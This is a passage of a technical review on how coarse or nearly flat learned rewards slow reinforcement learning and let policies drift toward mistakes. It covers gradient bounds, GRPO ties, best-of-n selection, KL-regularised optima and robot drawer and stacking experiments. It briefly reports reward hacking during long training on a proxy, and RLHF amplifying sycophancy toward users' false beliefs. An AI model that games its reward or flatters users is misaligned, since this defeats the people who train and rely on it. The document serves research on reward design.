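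Learned rewards give two outcomes equal scores when raters cannot tell them apart, whereas saturation in the loss only leaves large gaps between scores poorly determined. If a share p of raters prefers outcome a to outcome b, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(p/(1 − p)). The gap is 1.1 when 75% prefer a, 0.2 when 55% do, and 0 when raters split evenly. If raters cannot see the difference between cups at 7 cm and 8 cm in a photograph, a reward trained on their choices will give both the same score.

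A sigmoid removes distinctions more directly when a designer applies it to the reward itself. Raw scores of 0 and 2 become 0.5 and 0.88, but 6 and 8 become 0.9975 and 0.9997. If rewards within a margin of 0.05 count as equal, all raw scores above 3 are tied. *MARVL* used this flattening deliberately to suppress false peaks.

Using a model's confidence as the reward can also lose fine distinctions. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "True" when asked whether a robot has completed its task, so the model doesn't have to give a number. Probabilities are continuous, but they can cluster near 0 and 1, as the probability of "yes" mostly did in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* when a model was asked whether an answer was good. That probability agreed less well with ratings from 1 to 5 than did an average of the grades weighted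 by their probabilities.

### Information that the reward does not receive

A reward cannot separate two outcomes if its input is the same for both. A sharp photograph of a robot arm shows its position but not its speed. Estimating speed takes two frames and estimating acceleration takes three, for example with

(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/Δt²,

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are positions in successive frames and Δt is the time between them. A reward that scores each image separately gives an arm in a certain pose the same score whether it is gliding or jolting.

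Video shows how an attempt unfolded, but a judge's instructions can exclude that information from the grade. RoboReward receives the full video, but *From Demonstrations to Rewards* prompts it to judge only the final state and ignore how long the attempt took. A smooth attempt and a jerky one should then get the same grade if they leave the cup in the same place.

A model may also miss information that is in the video. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about simulated scenes, so the models did not have to put a number on what they saw. They were more accurate when two objects differed more in size, speed or duration of movement, and they often missed small differences. Almost all the models scored close to chance at telling motion paths apart. This suggests that models lose some distinctions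 before they have to turn them into a number.

The training data can also have gaps. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robot reward models give scores that are too high because they learn mainly from successful attempts. Laboratories avoid failures, which waste time and can damage hardware, and often delete the ones they record. A reward model trained only on clean pours has no examples to teach it how much to penalize a spill.

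Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with people's scores for real robot attempts. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts as people did when the task was picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% when it was using tools, where guessing gives 50%. In one video, a robot spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup, and two of the three models kept raising the reward, much as they would for a clean pour.

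A test of this explanation added examples of failure to the prompt of one of the reward models, which uses GPT-5. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Descriptions with videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt raised accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks used for evaluation, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

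One of the two main objections to their argument is that the training data of vision-language models already includes plenty of accident videos from the web. Tian and colleagues reply that those videos rarely show robots and don't include people's judgements of how bad each mistake was. The weak effect of written descriptions supports this reply, since general knowledge of what can go wrong was evidently not enough.

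The other objection is that cameras do not record force, touch or sound, so more failure videos would not help with mistakes that can only be detected that way. The reply is that people judge these attempts well without that information. This is convincing only if people judged from the same recordings as the models, because someone standing next to a robot can hear a collision that its cameras miss.

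### Thresholds and tolerances in code

Programmers create flat regions in a reward directly when they write a condition such as "distance below 5 cm". Every cup inside the limit scores 1 and every cup outside it scores 0. A narrow curve has a similar effect, as in GPT-5's walking reward, which hardly changed at low speeds. Tolerances are often sensible because they stop small measurement errors from affecting the score, but they become a problem when they are wider than the differences people care about.

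*One Model, Two Physical Stories*, a September 2026 audit by Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, used a tolerance of this kind to test Cosmos 3, an NVIDIA model that generates both video and text. In one test, a cube slid across a table until friction stopped it. A video counted as correct if the sliding distance was within half a cube-width or 25% of the true value, whichever was larger. At the highest starting speed, 1.8 metres per second, the true distance is about 9 cube-widths, so any slide between roughly 7 and 11 widths passed. The cube in the generated videos typically slid about 10 widths at every starting speed, which counted as correct at the highest one. If this rule were used as a reward, every slide within that range would get the same score.

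In another test, with a cube on a ramp, the camera showed only the first 4.5 cube-widths of a 15-width slide. The reading would have been about the same whether the cube slid 5 widths or all 15, however precise the code was.

The audit's main finding is that describing an object's position or motion in the prompt can change how it moves in the generated video. When the prompt gave only the scene and the friction, the cube on a slippery ramp stayed still in all eight videos. When the prompt also described where the cube should be at several moments, the cube slid in six of eight. Telling the model that a pendulum hangs still reduced the number of swinging pendulums from six or seven out of eight to three.

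Wording had much less effect on how far things moved. When Zollicoffer and colleagues asked for a swing 4 times the width of the pendulum's bob, the median swing was 7 times its width. Asking for a long slide down the ramp produced more movement than asking for a short one, but with only eight videos of each, the difference could be chance. The same model answered all 22 written questions about the physics correctly.

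These results concern a generator, which turns words into video, whereas a reward turns video into a score. They show that a model can produce the event described but get its size wrong, so it is worth checking whether rewards also miss differences in size. They are not evidence that any reward gives the same score to physically different outcomes.

### What more capable models could change

Even a perfect judge with five grades would give the same score to at least a fifth of all pairs of continuous outcomes, but a better judge can make fuller use of the grades it has. Kim and colleagues compared 17 judges and found that larger and stronger models generally separated good answers from bad ones better, and that their scores depended less on the numerical range of the scale.

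The slant task gives reason not to assume that general progress will fix the step from representation to words. In the supplementary results of *Anchored, Not Graded*, all 12 further models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, favoured a few angles. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45° for 301 of the 400 images, so two randomly chosen images got the same answer at least 57% of the time. Qwen3.6-35B answered 0° for 274. The GPT models gave more varied answers, but their errors were still large, and no model's answers accounted for more than 16% of the variation in slant. Stronger models may do better, since those tested date from May 2026 or earlier and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small model.

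Polka-dot folds are also unusual images, and developers have had little reason to train models on them. The researchers doubt that unfamiliarity explains the failure, because the probes worked and some clustering remained after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning removed about 90% of the error, which is roughly what one would expect if the task were simply new to the model. Developers could probably fix this failure easily if they needed to. A general-purpose reward is a harder problem because it has to handle quantities that nobody thought to train it on.

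Models have become better at counting objects in images. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to choose the number of objects in an image from a list of options between 1 and 100. The three weakest models were right 16% to 27% of the time and tended to repeat a few answers. The four strongest, released in 2024 or later, reached 71% to 84%. Linear probes could read the number from the vision part of both weak and strong models, which differed mainly in the later layers of the language part. This is consistent with better language models losing less of what the vision part has encoded, although probes show only a correlation. Even the strongest models were much less accurate above 20 objects, even though the options there were far apart, such as 46, 74 and 100.

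Progress has been uneven for other quantities. In Gao and colleagues' tests, newer models, from 2025, scored between 92% and 100% when comparing the sizes of objects, about as well as people. The models improved much less at judging how long a movement lasted. Rewards based on newer models might therefore detect smaller differences in size than before but still miss small differences in duration.

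More capable models help less with the other causes. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons still learns equal scores wherever the raters split evenly, and no model can infer an arm's acceleration from one sharp photograph. Missing examples of failures are easier to supply, since adding examples to the prompt helped GPT-5 without retraining. A tolerance in reward code is even easier to fix, because a programmer can edit the number directly.

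## How does a flat region slow or stop an optimiser?

The answer depends on whether the optimiser uses the size of the differences between scores or only their order.

### Why policy gradient needs differences in score

A policy's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities. Policy gradient moves them in the direction that raises the expected proxy reward fastest. If π(y) is the probability of outcome y and r(y) is its reward, that direction is

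∇E[r] = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ].

The vector ∇log π(y) points in the direction that makes y more likely. Statisticians call it the score function, although it has nothing to do with a judge's scores. It averages to zero over the policy's outcomes, because probabilities have to add up to 1 and making one outcome likelier makes others less likely. Subtracting the average reward r̄ therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

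∇E[r] = E[ (r(y) − r̄) ∇log π(y) ] = Cov(r, ∇log π).

So the gradient is the covariance of the reward with the score function. If all the policy's outcomes get the same reward, r(y) − r̄ is always zero, and so is the gradient. If the rewards differ only slightly, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality keeps the gradient small, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

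‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ √Var(r) × √E‖∇log π(y)‖².

Only the first factor, the square root of the reward variance, depends on the reward. It is the same whether or not the reward ranks outcomes correctly.

The cup judges show how much this can matter. Suppose a robot's cups land at distances that follow a bell curve around an average m, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and training can change only m. The gradient is then the rise in expected reward for each centimetre that m moves towards the mark:

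| Reward | Gradient when m is 10 cm | Gradient when m is 6 cm |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Smoother judge | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Three-grade judge | 0.0000015 | 0.12 |

At 10 cm, training starts 25 times more slowly with the smoother judge than with the true value, although both rank every pair of cups the same way. The three-grade judge's gradient is over 30,000 times smaller than the true value's, and all of it comes from the roughly one cup in 1.7 million that lands outside the middle band. At 6 cm, the three-grade judge's gradient is larger than the true value's, because about one cup in six lands within 5 cm of the mark and gets the top grade.

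In practice, training estimates the gradient from a sample of outcomes. If every sampled cup scores 0.5, a method that subtracts the average reward makes no update. A method that doesn't subtract it multiplies each score function by 0.5 and adds up the results. The sum is zero only on average, so m drifts at random.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by Razin et al., described this problem for language models. The expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero if the rewards for the model's answers have a small standard deviation. The paper attributes this to maximising expected reward with a softmax, the function that turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities. The same result holds for PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that maximises a substitute for the expected reward.

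Adam, the standard algorithm for applying the updates, does not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts. A prompt whose answers all score about the same still contributes almost nothing compared with the others, so a model could improve on most prompts while learning very little from that one.

### How long a nearly flat reward delays training

Razin and colleagues turned this limit on the gradient into a limit on training time. Let V be the variance of the proxy reward over the starting policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts. The time it takes for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least

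constant × V^(−1/3).

This holds for any prompt and any reward, including the proxy and the true reward. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and how strongly the parameters can affect the model's outputs. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. The formula does not include accuracy, so the delay is the same even for a reward that ranks every answer correctly.

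A small gradient at the start does not prove this, since the gradient could grow quickly once the parameters begin to move. The proof has to rule that out, which is why it also needs the higher derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Razin and colleagues show that these shrink along with the gradient when the variance is low. Their argument tracks the variance V(t) during training, with the KL penalty counted as part of the reward, and shows that

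dV/dt ≤ 24L²J² × V^(4/3),

where L is the maximum length of an answer and J measures how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw outputs. A low variance can therefore grow only slowly. Solving the inequality gives

V(t) ≤ V(0) / (1 − 8L²J² × V(0)^(1/3) × t)³.

The right-hand side becomes infinite at t = 1/(8L²J² × V(0)^(1/3)), which gives the exponent −1/3. Halfway to that time, the variance is at most eight times its starting value. Until the variance grows, the parameters stay close to where they began, and so does the expected value of every reward.

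The proof uses a limit on the gradient proportional to V^(1/3), which is probably looser than necessary. The length of the score function is at most 2LJ, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a tighter limit of 2LJ × √V. With this limit, the same steps give a minimum time proportional to V^(−1/2), so cutting the variance to a thousandth would lengthen the minimum time about 32-fold. Razin and colleagues also use the square root for tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

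The theorem describes training in infinitely small steps with exact gradients, whereas real training takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from samples. J could also grow a lot during training, which would weaken the limit. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but in their experiments variance still predicted how fast rewards rose.

In theory, two techniques could avoid the slow training. Natural policy gradient corrects for the shape of the landscape, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, that matrix would have nearly 8 billion billion entries. Entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for keeping its outcomes varied, often makes no noticeable difference for language models because they have so many possible outputs.

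A very inaccurate reward can train faster than a perfect one. Razin and colleagues construct a reward that gives one good answer a high score and gets nearly every other comparison wrong. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training on it still raises the true reward by the desired amount, in a time at most inversely proportional to the starting policy's probability of producing that one answer. A perfectly accurate but nearly flat reward can take arbitrarily longer. They prove this only for tabular policies and a fixed gain in true reward, so the result doesn't establish which reward gives the better policy in the end.

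### An experiment with seven rewards

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. Human ratings are expensive, so they used ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had compared. The proxies differed in the share of pairs that Pythia had written, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the gaps between its scores, and the seventh was ArmoRM itself.

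| Reward | Variance over Pythia's answers | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

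They trained Pythia with each reward for six passes through the prompts and repeated every run three times. The training method was RLOO, a form of policy gradient that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. The correlations below relate each property of a reward to the gains after the first pass:

| Property of the reward | Correlation with gain in the reward used for training | Correlation with gain in true reward |
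|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's answers | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

Variance almost completely determined how fast the training reward rose. A combination of variance and accuracy best predicted the true reward, as one would expect, since improving an inaccurate proxy raises the true reward less.

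The set of rewards includes a perfectly accurate one that was built to have low variance, so the negative correlations for accuracy do not mean that accuracy is harmful. A different set could give a positive correlation. The sample is also very small. The published rank correlations appear to cover just six rewards, since they match the table of rewards only if ArmoRM itself is left out.

The perfectly accurate reward with small gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes, training on a proxy could even raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. ArmoRM's variance was 0.256, less than half that of the three proxies with the highest variance.

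This advantage did not last through longer training on a proxy, when the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. For the same true reward, Pythia also usually stayed closer to its starting point when trained on the more accurate rewards. A large variance speeds up training in whatever direction the proxy rewards, so it helps only while that direction is roughly right.

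In experiments with public reward models, Razin and colleagues found that the best choice differed from one language model to another. They compared four reward models that scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, a test of accuracy. The lowest-scoring one, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward. The most accurate model was not always the best choice. Choosing a reward model therefore requires measuring both its accuracy and its reward variance on answers from the language model to be trained.

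### Ties and near-ties within a group

GRPO, which compares answers within a group, gives each one an advantage that sets how strongly to reinforce it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ),

where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In a tied group every advantage is zero, which is why it produces no update, although any KL penalty that the training applies separately can still pull the policy back towards its starting point.

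With the three-grade cup judge, the number of wasted groups depends on where the robot's cups land. If they land evenly over the whole 20 cm, about 7% of groups of four get identical grades. If 90% land in the middle band and 10% in the top one, 43% of groups of eight get identical grades. When exactly one cup in a group of eight reaches the top band, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the other seven gets −0.38, so GRPO discourages a placement at 5.1 cm exactly as much as one at 14.9 cm.

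Near-ties are different because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has cups at 8, 9, 10 and 11 cm. The smoother judge scores them 0.504, 0.502, 0.500 and 0.498. Their true values are 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, which are 25 times further apart. But the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both cases, if δ is small enough to ignore. Without noise, GRPO removes the 25-fold slowdown. This does not contradict the theorem about training time, because it describes a method that does not divide by the standard deviation.

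The result changes if each score also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The four scores from the smoother judge have a standard deviation of only 0.0022, so the noise is about 22 times as large as the signal. GRPO still scales the advantages to their usual size, so it makes a full-sized update in an almost random direction. If the same noise were added to the true values, it would be slightly smaller than the signal, and the update would usually point in the right direction.

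Multiplying the rewards by a constant has the same weakness. It raises the variance, but also the noise in the estimated gradient. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, scaling the rewards did not change the trends. They suggest scaling might work better with more sampled answers per prompt, which would reduce the noise.

A judge that gives every answer the same score does not always stop training, because its score may be only one part of the reward. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a language model called a planner, which writes out reasoning for a second model, the executor. The executor stays fixed and uses the reasoning to write a program or answer a maths problem. The planner's reward was

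0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift.

Success is 1 if the executor's result passes a check and 0 if it fails. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning, and uplift is the improvement in the executor's success rate compared with having no reasoning.

Now suppose a judge gives all the reasoning in a group the same quality score c. Han and colleagues prove that the expected reward becomes

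0.5(1 + c) × q − 0.5c × q₀,

where q is the executor's success rate with a particular piece of reasoning and q₀ is its success rate without any. Both c and q₀ are the same for the whole group, so only q affects the ranking. The judge contributes nothing to the order, and training continues on success alone. If the judge's score were the entire reward, the group would produce no update.

The reward was nearly flat when an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded the reasoning, because it gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. The resulting planner led to a success rate of 51.5% on programming tests, close to the 52.3% from training on success alone, as the lemma predicts. A reward model trained to grade reasoning raised the rate to 54.9%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small model, so a stronger one might have used more of the scale.

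Even when a judge doesn't distinguish between samples, the rest of the reward can contain noise that GRPO magnifies. If two pieces of reasoning each give the executor a 50% chance of success, then half the time one will pass and the other will fail. GRPO reinforces the one that passed, although both are equally useful.

### Best-of-n selection from tied candidates

The smoother cup judge always picks the nearest cup, but the three-grade judge often leaves several cups tied for first place. Suppose that n cups land independently and evenly over the 20 cm, and a random draw breaks ties. True values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so selecting on the true value gives an average of n/(n + 1). With the judge, there are three cases:

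- At least one cup gets the top grade, with probability 1 − 0.75ⁿ. The selected cup has an average true value of 0.875, the midpoint of the top band.
- No cup gets the top grade but at least one gets the middle grade, with probability 0.75ⁿ − 0.25ⁿ. The average is 0.5.
- Every cup gets the bottom grade, with probability 0.25ⁿ. The average is 0.125.

Weighting the three averages by their probabilities gives these results:

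| Number of cups | Average true value, selecting on true value | Average true value, selecting on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.641 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.755 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.837 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.875 |

The judge does fairly well with few candidates, because the main task then is avoiding bad cups. With four candidates, it achieves 85% of the possible improvement over a single random cup. But its average can never exceed 0.875, which corresponds to a cup 2.5 cm from the mark. Once at least one cup almost always reaches the top band, extra candidates only add ties. The gap in the last row is more than four times the gap with two cups.

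For the robot whose cups always land between 6 and 14 cm, every candidate gets the same proxy score, so the selected cup's true value averages 0.5 however many candidates there are. Selecting the best of 16 cups by true value would raise that average to 0.68.

Small but correctly ordered score differences therefore slow an ordinary gradient method but leave ranking intact, while exact ties harm both. This assumes noiseless scores. If each score from the smoother judge has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, a cup at 6 cm outscores one at 14 cm only 59% of the time, so near-ties harm best-of-n selection too.

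### Search without gradients

Some optimisers change a candidate at random and keep the new version if its score is at least as high. In a flat region, every change passes this test, so the search becomes a random walk.

In the cup task, suppose each cup lands exactly where the robot aims, and the search moves the aim half a centimetre inwards or outwards at random at every step. If the reward falls steadily with distance, the search rejects every outward move and takes an average of 20 steps to get from 10 cm to 5 cm. With the three-grade judge, it accepts moves in both directions within the middle band and rejects only those beyond 15 cm, where the grade would fall. It then takes an average of 310 steps to reach 5 cm. Halving the step size doubles the average to 40 steps with the steadily falling reward, but roughly quadruples it to 1,220 with the three-grade judge.

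This quadratic growth is typical of narrow plateaus that a search can cross in only one dimension. Doerr and Kelley (2023) note in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* that the expected time to cross such a plateau is at most quadratic in its length. Plateaus with more dimensions can take much longer to cross, because a random walk can stray in many more directions.

*Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus* (Antipov and Doerr, 2018) analyses how a simple evolutionary algorithm behaves on a flat region. The algorithm keeps one candidate, a string of n bits, and mutates it at random with the goal of making every bit 1. The score is normally the number of 1s, but all strings with 1 to k wrong bits get the same score, and only the string of all 1s scores higher.

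Suppose n = 100, k = 2, and each step flips one random bit. When two bits are wrong, the chance of correcting one of them is 2 in 100, so this takes 50 steps on average. When one bit is wrong, the next step has a 1 in 100 chance of finishing the task. Otherwise it spoils a correct bit, and the algorithm accepts the change because the score stays the same. Getting from two wrong bits to none therefore takes 5,100 steps on average. If the score counted every correct bit, the algorithm would reject the harmful changes and finish in about 150 steps.

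Antipov and Doerr prove that, for any fixed k of at least 2 and large n, the expected total time is approximately

nᵏ / (k! × P),

where P is the probability that a mutation flips between 1 and k bits. The top part divided by k! is roughly the number of strings on the plateau, so the algorithm takes about as many useful mutations as there are places to look. With 100 bits and one flip per step, that is about 5,000 steps for k = 2, 167,000 for k = 3 and 4.2 million for k = 4. The approach to the plateau adds little, since it takes time proportional to at most n log n, as *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) explains. Inside the plateau, the expected change in score per step is zero, so the score cannot measure progress.

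The extreme case is the Needle problem, in which every string except the perfect one gets the same score. Doerr and Kelley derive an exact formula for the average time to find the perfect string. For strings of n bits, where each bit flips with probability 1/n, it gives about 1.6 × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 bits this is about 1.7 million steps, although there are only 1.05 million strings. Checking every string once would be faster, because the optimiser moves at random and revisits strings it has already tried.

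Changing how the algorithm mutates its candidate helps very little, because it affects only P in Antipov and Doerr's formula, and P can't exceed 1. Information from outside the plateau can help much more. Antipov and Doerr show that an algorithm designed for this problem can use the scores of strings beyond the plateau to work out how far it is from the perfect string, and so find it in time proportional to n log n. They caution that this doesn't make the problem easy for ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which don't use the scores in this way.

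## What does an optimiser choose when the reward cannot tell outcomes apart?

Once a robot trained with the three-grade cup judge puts every cup within 5 cm of the mark, the judge no longer affects where in that area the cups land. If the objective has a KL penalty, the starting policy determines where they land. A small penalty on effort can determine this instead. Without either penalty, the result depends on the training algorithm and on chance.

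### Equal scores under a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the starting policy's probability of outcome y, and π(y) the trained policy's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's outcomes, so the objective from the first section is

E[ r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ].

Papers usually write β for λ. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds the best policy by rearranging this into

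λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) over all outcomes, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Under this best policy, each outcome's probability is its starting probability times exp(r/λ), divided by Z.

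For two outcomes a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ).

If a and b have the same reward, the last factor is 1, so the two outcomes keep their starting probability ratio at any value of λ (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. In those terms, a and b are two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, so they keep their prior odds.

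Suppose a robot's cups land in only four places:

| Distance | Judge's score | Starting share | Best policy, λ = 0.25 | Best policy, λ = 0.1 | Best policy for true value, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 1 | 5% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 43.7% |
| 4 cm | 1 | 15% | 54.9% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 10 cm | 0.5 | 50% | 24.8% | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| 18 cm | 0 | 30% | 2.0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

When training uses the judge's scores, cups at 4 cm stay three times as common as cups at 2 cm, and both become more common as lower-scoring cups become less common. Training on the true value would make the two close to equally common, because it rewards the nearer cups, those at 2 cm, more.

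As the KL penalty's weight λ shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the starting policy restricted to top-scoring outcomes, here 25% at 2 cm and 75% at 4 cm. At λ = 0, every policy that always gets the top score is equally good. Even a very weak KL penalty therefore breaks the tie, but only if training can reach the best policy. Dymetman argues that real models often cannot represent that policy, and that a small λ then favours policies that concentrate on a few valid answers.

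In a toy example, three of five possible answers are valid. One candidate policy gives a valid answer 93% of the time and keeps the valid answers in their starting proportions. Another gives a valid answer 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second policy has the higher objective whenever λ, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, is below about 0.064, because the extra 5 points of validity then outweigh its larger penalty.

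### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The same formula applies when one of the tied outcomes is a mistake. If a mistake scores about as high as a success, and most other outcomes score much lower, training should make both the mistake and the success more common. Luo and colleagues tested this in *CriticHack*.

A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. At the start, 17.2% of attempts succeeded, 14.1% were wrong-drawer failures, and most of the rest achieved little.

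The reward models watched eight frames of each attempt. Robometer returned a probability of success, and Lee and colleagues' RoboReward-8B returned its expected grade. As a control, other runs used the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run trained on 5,040 attempts, and Luo and colleagues compared the policies on the same 512 test scenarios before and after training:

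| Reward used for training | Runs | Change in success, percentage points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose in all eight runs with a learned reward. The control runs used the same task, starting policy and training method, so the learned rewards caused the difference. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training was going well.

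Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. The probability that a success outscored a failure of any kind, a measure called AUROC, was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, even though the figure against wrong-drawer failures alone was the 0.539 given earlier. The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC against all failures = w × AUROC against wrong-drawer failures + (1 − w) × AUROC against other failures,

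where w is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, so w was 0.17. With an AUROC of 0.914 against other failures, the formula gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

The reward models Robometer and RoboReward-8B could recognise the action but not which drawer was opened. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero. When they changed it to name the upper drawer, both models still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

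The training data for both models included videos paired with the wrong instruction. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) took these instructions from different tasks and set the progress target to zero. But these instructions usually differ from the correct one in much more than which of two similar objects they name. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the same scene.

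### Predicting the effect before training

The formula for the best policy also shows which kinds of outcome will grow. For a large λ, exp(r/λ) is approximately 1 + r/λ, so the new share of a class of outcomes c is approximately

p₀(c) × (1 + (average reward in c − average reward overall)/λ).

Weak optimisation therefore makes a class of outcomes more common when its average reward is above the overall average, even if successes score higher. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) identified the same condition for language models that learn to endorse users' false beliefs.

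In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. RoboReward-8B's averages were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.79. Both models scored successes and wrong-drawer failures well above the overall average, so the formula predicts that both outcomes become more frequent.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. It uses a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, each labelled with its outcome and scored by the candidate reward. The check flags the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training.

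The most informative test was a stacking task, because the check predicted different results for different arrangements of the same objects. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack usually took the place of a correct one. Robometer's average scores with a nearly red decoy were:

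| Cube on the block | Picked up from the first position | Picked up from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Nearly red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Choosing the right cube raised the score by only 0.03 to 0.06, while choosing the second position raised it by 0.15 to 0.18. The reward barely depended on which cube was chosen, so the higher score for the second position determined which cube the robot would learn to stack.

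The check therefore predicted more wrong stacks when the decoy was in the second position, and in that arrangement they rose from 20% to 69%. It predicted no increase when the two cubes swapped places, or when the robot trained with both a nearly red decoy and a blue one and the target was in the first position. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero in both of these cases. Training on the simulator's success signal removed wrong stacks even in the arrangement the check had flagged.

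The formula's predictions of how much outcomes change deserve less weight than its predictions of the direction of change. For the drawer task with Robometer, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 percentage points, and the measured rise over eight runs was 10.2. But Luo and colleagues chose λ to match the rise in reward they measured after training. The formula also only reweights what the starting policy already does, whereas training can create new behaviour.

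In smaller experiments, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, each of which made the robot move in a particular way. The formula describes the drawer policy almost exactly in these experiments, and optimisation could go much further. In the two runs that used GRPO with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell to 4 in both. Some wrong-drawer attempts had the highest scores, so strong optimisation replaced successes with them. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 settings in the smaller experiments, so the effect is not universal.

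### Robot trials and a repair

Luo and colleagues also ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm without further training, in 120 trials for each condition:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with the re-rendered reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

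For wrong-drawer failures, Robometer and the simulator's measurement differed by 14.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain.

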